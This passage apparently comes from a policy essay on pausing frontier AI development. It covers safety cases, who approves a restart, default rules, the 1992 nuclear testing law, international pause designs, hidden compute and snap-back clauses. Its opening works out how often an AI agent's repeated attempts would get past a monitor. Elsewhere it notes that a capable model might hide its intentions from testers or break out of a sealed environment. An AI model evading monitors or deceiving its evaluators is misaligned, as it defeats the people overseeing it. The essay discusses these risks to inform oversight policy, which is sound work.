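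The auditors would then consider these together. If staff stop the agent at the first alert, it has about a 2% chance of getting an attempt past the monitor. If they let it make 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This treats the attempts as independent, which favors the company because an agent may learn from its failures. The monitor can therefore be fairly good or nearly useless, depending on what the staff do. OpenAI's on-call team let its tests continue after the alert of 27 June, so auditors would be right to ask for proof of the third point.

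A case can also go wrong if it relies on the wrong tests. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI measured only what agents could do alone.

#### The AI Futures Project's objections

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) criticises a plan in which companies keep developing models until auditors reject a safety case. Some of Westover's objections are much weaker once every company has stopped development.

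One objection is that a plan to pause only when danger is close would act too late. Another is that checking only whether a company can deploy a model safely ignores the risk that someone steals the company's methods. A company might also avoid tests on which its model could misbehave, and the public would then know less about what AI can do. If companies needed a successful safety case to restart, they would have to run those tests first, and the regulator could also require proof of good security.

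The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is Westover's claim that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover argues that auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies and investors pressed for approval, and that development would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If the exit test depended on such a case, a strict auditor would reject every one, so the pause might never end, while a weak auditor would accept the first plausible document. Because the judgements would be loose, an auditor could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

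Westover would first limit the compute companies devote to AI research or stop them from using recent models for that research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that compute limits are not based on actual risk. A 15% cap would let a company use its whole allowance on its most dangerous experiment but forbid a competitor from using 16% on harmless ones. A company that found a reliable way to control its models would not get any more compute. Someone would also still have to judge the risk before lifting the cap, which makes it harder to end than to start.

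Both approaches eventually need the same science of risk assessment, and the disagreement is about what to do until it exists. Compute limits seem the better choice until then, since an auditor can at least check them. Meanwhile, regulators could accept safety cases for activities that already have good tests, such as small training runs in a sealed environment, and learn from their mistakes before judging a frontier model.

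### Who approves the restart?

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further progress "green-lighting". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a system that includes green-lighting is harder to design, because the people who approve a model need to understand it and because it is hard to give several countries a say without also sharing algorithms and other secrets.

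One option is to halt first and design the approval process later. In an emergency, this avoids an argument that could delay the halt. But Carlsmith warns that approval could become urgent quite quickly unless the halt stays fully effective worldwide for a long time. A legislature that had put off designing the process would then have to do it in a hurry, under pressure from those losing money.

In the United States, Congress and an agency could split the decision to end a pause. Congress can set in advance how much risk the public should accept, which is a political choice, and the agency can make the technical finding of whether a particular model meets that standard. For example, Congress might require that the chance of an AI agent escaping be below one in 1,000 a year, and the agency would then judge whether a company had shown this. If the agency did both, experts would be choosing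 how much danger everyone else must live with, and if Congress did both, members would be voting on test results that few of them understood.

The agency also has to be able to decide. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to rule on cases because the Senate had confirmed no replacements. If a similar board had to approve every AI restart, vacancies could extend the pause for five years without a vote. An AI statute should therefore name an official to decide when the board cannot.

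### Pauses that never end and pauses that companies wait out

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett worried that a temporary halt would become permanent. Germany's nuclear policy gives some support to this worry. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. By the summer it had decided to close all its reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023.

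There are particular reasons to expect this with AI. A capable model might hide its intentions from its testers, so companies might be unable to prove that a model is safe. Unused chips and methods would also accumulate during a pause, making a restart look more dangerous each year and giving legislators another reason to wait. People who joined the campaign to protect jobs or the environment would have no reason to leave it when the safety work was done. The data center bill already combines safety, employment and environmental aims.

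A very long pause would make patients wait longer for any medicines that AI could help discover. Also, as chips and methods improved, smaller groups could train powerful models, so the government would have to watch more people more closely to enforce the same rule.

Temporary halts can end quickly. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and at a conference in February 1975 they agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume. The scientists who wrote the precautions had stopped their own experiments and badly wanted to restart them. Letting the people who paused set the terms for resuming is faster than leaving the decision to outsiders, but AI companies, unlike the biologists, would have billions of dollars at stake in getting lenient rules.

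Supporters of a pause often fear the opposite, that companies will wait for it to end. A company that knows the end date can lease chips starting that day, keep its staff busy preparing data, and give the safety study as little help as the law allows. If the danger hasn't changed when the pause ends, the government has delayed it by a year and gained little else.

Marcus (2026), who signed the 2023 letter, thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, until there are "much better ideas about regulation and alignment", but opposes a permanent ban by one country in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Many people probably want something close to this from a pause, but it is hard to put into a statute because legislators would have to either set the number of years or say which ideas would be good enough.

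### One timeline under two default rules

Which of these fears is more realistic depends on the default rule. In a hypothetical example, Congress pauses large training runs from 1 January 2028, with the first term ending on 31 December. An agency has until 1 December to produce a test of whether AI agents can break out of a sealed environment.

In April the agency asks for models to try its test on. The leading company spends three months arguing about trade secrets. The agency misses its deadline and expects to finish on 1 March 2029. In December, 55 senators want to keep the pause until the test is ready and 45 want it to end. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the Senate passes nothing.

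| Event | If the pause lapses by default | If the pause continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2028: company stalls | It gains, because the test will miss the deadline | It loses, because its own restart comes later |
| 31 December: Senate splits 55 to 45 for keeping the pause | Pause ends; the 45 win | Pause continues; the 55 win |
| 1 March 2029: test is ready | Companies have been training untested models for two months | Companies can take the test, but need a new law to restart |
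| June 2029: Senate splits 58 to 42 for ending the pause | The pause is already over | Pause continues; the 42 win |

Without the company's delay, the test would have been ready on 1 December 2028, in time for the deadline. Three months of arguing let the company avoid the test altogether under the lapse rule. If the pause continued by default instead, the company would lose three more months of training through the same delay. For the cluster in the earlier compensation example, which loses $30 million a month when it can only serve customers, that delay would cost the owner $90 million. Continuing the pause by default therefore gives companies a strong reason to help with the study.

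A pause that continues until Congress repeals it gives the government an incentive to delay. An agency that is behind schedule can take another year, and senators who want a permanent ban need only 41 votes to block repeal. The president may matter even more, because a president who favoured the pause could veto a repeal. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators could keep the pause in place. If the pause instead lapsed unless Congress extended it, a president who disliked it would have the same power to block an extension.

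Ending a pause too early is harder to correct than ending it too late. Congress can end a pause that has run three months too long, although companies and their customers will have lost that time. It can also reimpose a pause that ended three months too early, but by then companies may have trained models that they cannot untrain. This favours continuing a pause when the overrun would be short, but the argument weakens as the overrun lengthens and the losses grow.

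A drafter could fix much of the problem by automatically releasing any company that passes the test, so that a restart would not ordinarily require Congress to act. The continuation column would then change in March 2029. A company that passed could restart that month, and the 42 senators who blocked the repeal in June could not have delayed it.

If the agency is still late, the default does not have to be all or nothing. The law could continue the full halt for 90 days if the test is not ready by 31 December, then loosen it to a 15% cap on research compute. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by doing nothing. Companies could resume some of their work without having to win a vote but would still need the test to resume the rest, and the agency would know that its control would weaken on a set date.

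## How could a pause hold if other countries keep going?

A country that pauses AI development alone may lose its lead to a rival, and its pause would not protect anyone from an accident with the rival's models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused while other countries continued, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

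This threat also weakens support for a pause at home. Companies that want a repeal can point to each impressive Chinese model, without having to show that the pause was a bad idea when it began. If an extension depended on two or three votes, one intelligence report about a secret training run could end the pause.

Legislators can try to deal with both problems by making the pause depend on what other countries do. Congress did this with nuclear tests in 1992.

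### The 1992 nuclear testing law

In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, and many members of Congress began to ask why the United States was still testing. In June 1992, according to the environmental group LCV, the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt unless the president certified that a former Soviet republic had tested. The version that became law came from Senators Mark Hatfield, Jim Exon and George Mitchell. The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* gives the Senate vote as 55 to 40. President George H. W. Bush objected to the testing section but signed the bill on 2 October 1992 because it also funded energy and water projects.

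Section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) set out three stages:

1. Until 1 July 1993, nine months after the halt began, the United States could not test at all.
2. From then until 30 September 1996, it could carry out up to 15 tests, mostly to check new safety features in its warheads. Before any test, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to block the plan. The report had to include a plan for a worldwide test ban by the end of this stage.
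3. After 30 September 1996, the United States could not test unless a foreign state did, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

The second stage addressed the strongest objection to a ban, that old warheads might be unsafe. An AI pause could similarly allow a fixed number of large training runs for safety research, as long as Congress had time to reject the plan for each one.

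The United States never used any of the 15 tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the halt, on condition that no other country tested first. China tested that October. Clinton told officials to prepare to resume testing but extended the halt again. Congress set aside about $211 million for fiscal 1994 to maintain the Nevada test site and the ability to resume testing (*50 USC 2531*). France and China both tested in 1996. That September the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force.

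India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, followed by Pakistan. Under the wording of the 1992 law, India's first test ended the American ban on testing, which had lasted less than two years. The United States could legally have resumed testing, but successive presidents saw little to gain from it, so the halt continued for decades, even after North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

The law had two drafting faults that an AI statute could avoid. A nuclear test by any foreign state, however small or friendly, would end the ban for good, whereas the House version had counted only tests by former Soviet republics. The law also named nobody to decide whether a test had happened. In August 1997 instruments picked up a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site, and some American officials suspected a nuclear test. The tremor was an undersea earthquake, but the ban would have ended if the government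 had treated it as a test.

The precedent also makes a reciprocal pause look easier than it would be for AI. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about half of all the tests in history, so a worldwide halt preserved its lead, and its bombs kept working whatever other countries did. An American AI company that stopped would still have its models, but its lead would shrink every month that Chinese companies continued. An AI pause would also be harder to verify, because seismometers around the world can detect a large underground explosion, while a training run looks from the outside much like any other use of a data center.

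### Four designs for an international pause

| Design | What has to happen first | How others check | How long it lasts | What happens if someone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | The United States and China both join | Chips in declared sites, inspectors, spying | No end date, possibly decades | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its AI chips |
| Plan A | China accepts an American offer | Joint control of new chips, audited data centers | Superintelligence waits until about 2040 | The country risks losing its newest computers |
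| Compute Pause Button | A training run would pass a compute limit | Limits built into chips, a chip registry, audits | Temporary, with a limit that experts revise | Its chips could stop when their licences expire |
| Anthropic's statement | Leading labs in several countries accept the same terms | Each lab can confirm that the others have stopped | Temporary, until conditions the labs agree on | Left open, but each lab's promise depends on the others |

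Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each country must move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that inspectors can visit.

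The draft deals well with outdated thresholds. The head of its technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council starts with just two members, the United States and China.

The draft's rule on surprise inspections is much weaker. The council's two members, China and the United States, must both approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In a two-member council, that rule would let either country force an inspection. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would help prevent abuse.

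A country could leave only if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", and during the one-year notice period it would have to hand over or disable its AI chips. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be the least likely to comply. The draft therefore also lets members sabotage or even bomb a data center as a last resort, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

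In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario of what its forecasters think governments should do. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (*AI 2040*). The delay is mostly a slowdown, with a halt partway through. The two countries let companies train steadily better models under a shared ceiling, then halt progress in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the most brilliant people. They spend the following years using those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

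In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, gives two reasons the deal must not go too slowly. Arms agreements tend to break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years before the United States left it. Chips and methods also keep improving, so someone could eventually train a dangerous model on equipment small enough to hide. A pause with no end date, like the one in the MIRI draft, would be exposed to both problems for longer. But an agreement that promises more capable AI by a certain year could pressure officials to approve the AI before the safety work is done.

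*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would enforce a pause mainly through hardware. Chips would either be unable to exceed a set amount of computation or need regular licences to keep working. Governments would also control how many chips factories make and track who buys them. If the hardware worked, a country that left the agreement could not simply switch its chips back to training. However, some of these mechanisms still need to be developed, and the many chips already in use were not built with them.

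Anthropic's June 2026 statement is more about companies than governments. Its conditions for a pause are that well-resourced labs "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026) and that each can verify that the others have really stopped (Quartz, 2026). These conditions would keep any one lab from gaining by cheating, but one leading lab's refusal could be enough to prevent the pause from starting. A company also cannot promise what its government will do. Fudan University researchers point out that eight American technology firms agreed in May to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, which a Chinese company would be unlikely to be allowed to inspect.

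### How big a secret project could inspectors miss?

A hidden cluster matters only if it is large enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes, and calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. The training times below follow from that figure.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
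|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Quite hard | 4 months | 32 years |

A strict limit is much harder to police than a loose one. A thousand hidden chips could break a limit of 10^24 operations in under two weeks, but would need three years to break a limit of 10^26. The three-year figure assumes that training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the same chips, using the methods available a year from now, could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations in about 13 months. At the sixfold rate in Epoch AI's more recent estimate, they would need about six months.

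MIRI's draft agreement would ban research into better training methods, which is the part most likely to offend scientists and the hardest to check. Its backers estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for officials to interview. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers, who might be the best source of information about a small secret project.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, the undiscovered 1.5% would equal 15,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 11 weeks. The forecasters think a project that size would take more than a decade to produce runaway self-improvement. Even if they are right, the project could break a training limit long before it became a serious military threat, so an agreement needs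 a way to respond to such a violation without abandoning the whole pause.

### Should the United States pause first or negotiate first?

In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He would keep America's lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and use some of that lead to slow down.

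Lifland would pause before negotiating, partly to "signal seriousness to China". If a country asks its rival to stop while continuing its own development, the rival may suspect that the request is only an attempt to win.

Two unilateral Soviet pauses in nuclear testing had different results. Gorbachev halted tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 19 months. His second halt, in October 1991, helped produce an American one within a year. A unilateral pause seems to work as a signal when the other side already has reasons to stop.

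Timing is the main difficulty with pausing first. Suppose the American lead is six months. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days after it takes effect to register and move their chips, which leaves about two months for negotiations, and arms control treaties usually take years. The monitoring technology in Plan A would need another year or two. China could also use up the American lead by negotiating slowly.

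Lifland's plan is easier to defend if the first pause is short, perhaps 90 days, with a published end date, and is extended only if China starts a matching halt that satellites and a few inspectors can roughly check. The export controls in Amodei's approach may preserve the time needed for a slowdown, but they also give China a reason to treat any proposal as part of an effort to hold it back.

### What China has said

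Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay was largely about those controls. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said at a press conference that all parties should work together on AI, and that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei had also asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

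This was a rejection of one plan, and it leaves open whether China would accept a more equal one. According to the same Associated Press report, President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants faster work on preventing AI security risks. The Fudan researchers were more pessimistic, arguing that no state wants to restrict its own capabilities and that a pause led by companies could become a tool in the rivalry between countries. The United States was no more encouraging, with President Trump saying "whoever wins AI, wins" the day before Guo spoke.

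China might benefit from a fair pause, since it is behind and could otherwise fall further behind. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't resolve this conflict, because the two governments would still disagree about who should be ahead when the pause ends.

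### A snap-back clause

A snap-back clause restores an earlier state of affairs when another party breaks its word. The 2015 Iran deal had one, which let a single participant start a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. For an American AI pause, a clause might read as follows:

1. American developers may not start training runs above 10^26 operations.
2. The president may suspend this limit after certifying, from at least two independent kinds of evidence, that a developer in a named country is training above it.
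3. Before certifying, the president must ask that country's government for an explanation within five days and an inspection within one day after that.
4. During the suspension, American developers may train models as large as the rival's run, but no larger.
5. The limit returns after 60 days unless Congress votes to extend the suspension.

Unlike the 1992 law, this clause specifies who decides and restores the pause by default. The fourth part prevents a small violation from setting off an unlimited race.

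The remaining danger is a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance in any quarter that China is secretly training above the limit. American intelligence would detect a real violation 80% of the time, but would also report one 10% of the time when there was none. Over 100 quarters, it would catch about four of five real violations and raise about 9.5 false alarms in the other 95 quarters, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. Even if China never cheated, there would be a 57% chance of at least one false alarm within two years.

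Requiring two kinds of evidence would make false alarms much less common. If each kind had the same error rates and the two were independent, both would falsely indicate a violation at once only 1% of the time. The chance of a false alarm over two years would fall to about 8%, and roughly three-quarters of alarms would be real. But the government would miss 36% of real violations instead of 20%.

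Independent sources of evidence are also hard to find. Large data centers use about as much electricity as aluminium smelters, so a power company's records and a satellite photograph of the power lines could both make the same smelter look like a data center. An informant inside the site would be a much better second source.

The risk roughly doubles if China adopts a matching clause. After a false American alarm, companies in the United States would start real training runs. China would correctly detect those runs and suspend its own limit, and the pause could collapse even though nobody had cheated. If both countries acted on alarms from a single source, a pause that both honored would have only a 19% chance of lasting two years without a false alarm. If each country required two sources, the chance would be 85%.

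The clause would be safer if it depended on something inspectors can see. Satellite images can show a large building that uses a lot of power, but not whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. The clause could instead apply when a country has an undeclared cluster of more than 10,000 chips or refuses an inspection. A 10,000-chip cluster would need about four months to finish a 10^26 run, so the president could spend a month checking the evidence while the rival completed only about a quarter of the run. A site with 100,000 chips could finish in 12 days but would be very hard to hide.

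Paused companies would also want the alarm to be true, because they would gain from a suspension of the pause. A president who had never liked the pause would want this too, and could certify weak evidence, knowing that judges seldom overrule the government on secret intelligence. The 60-day limit would give Congress time to see the evidence in a closed session before deciding whether to let the suspension continue. Companies could finish training models before then, so the law should also require them to keep any model trained during a suspension out of use until Congress had voted.
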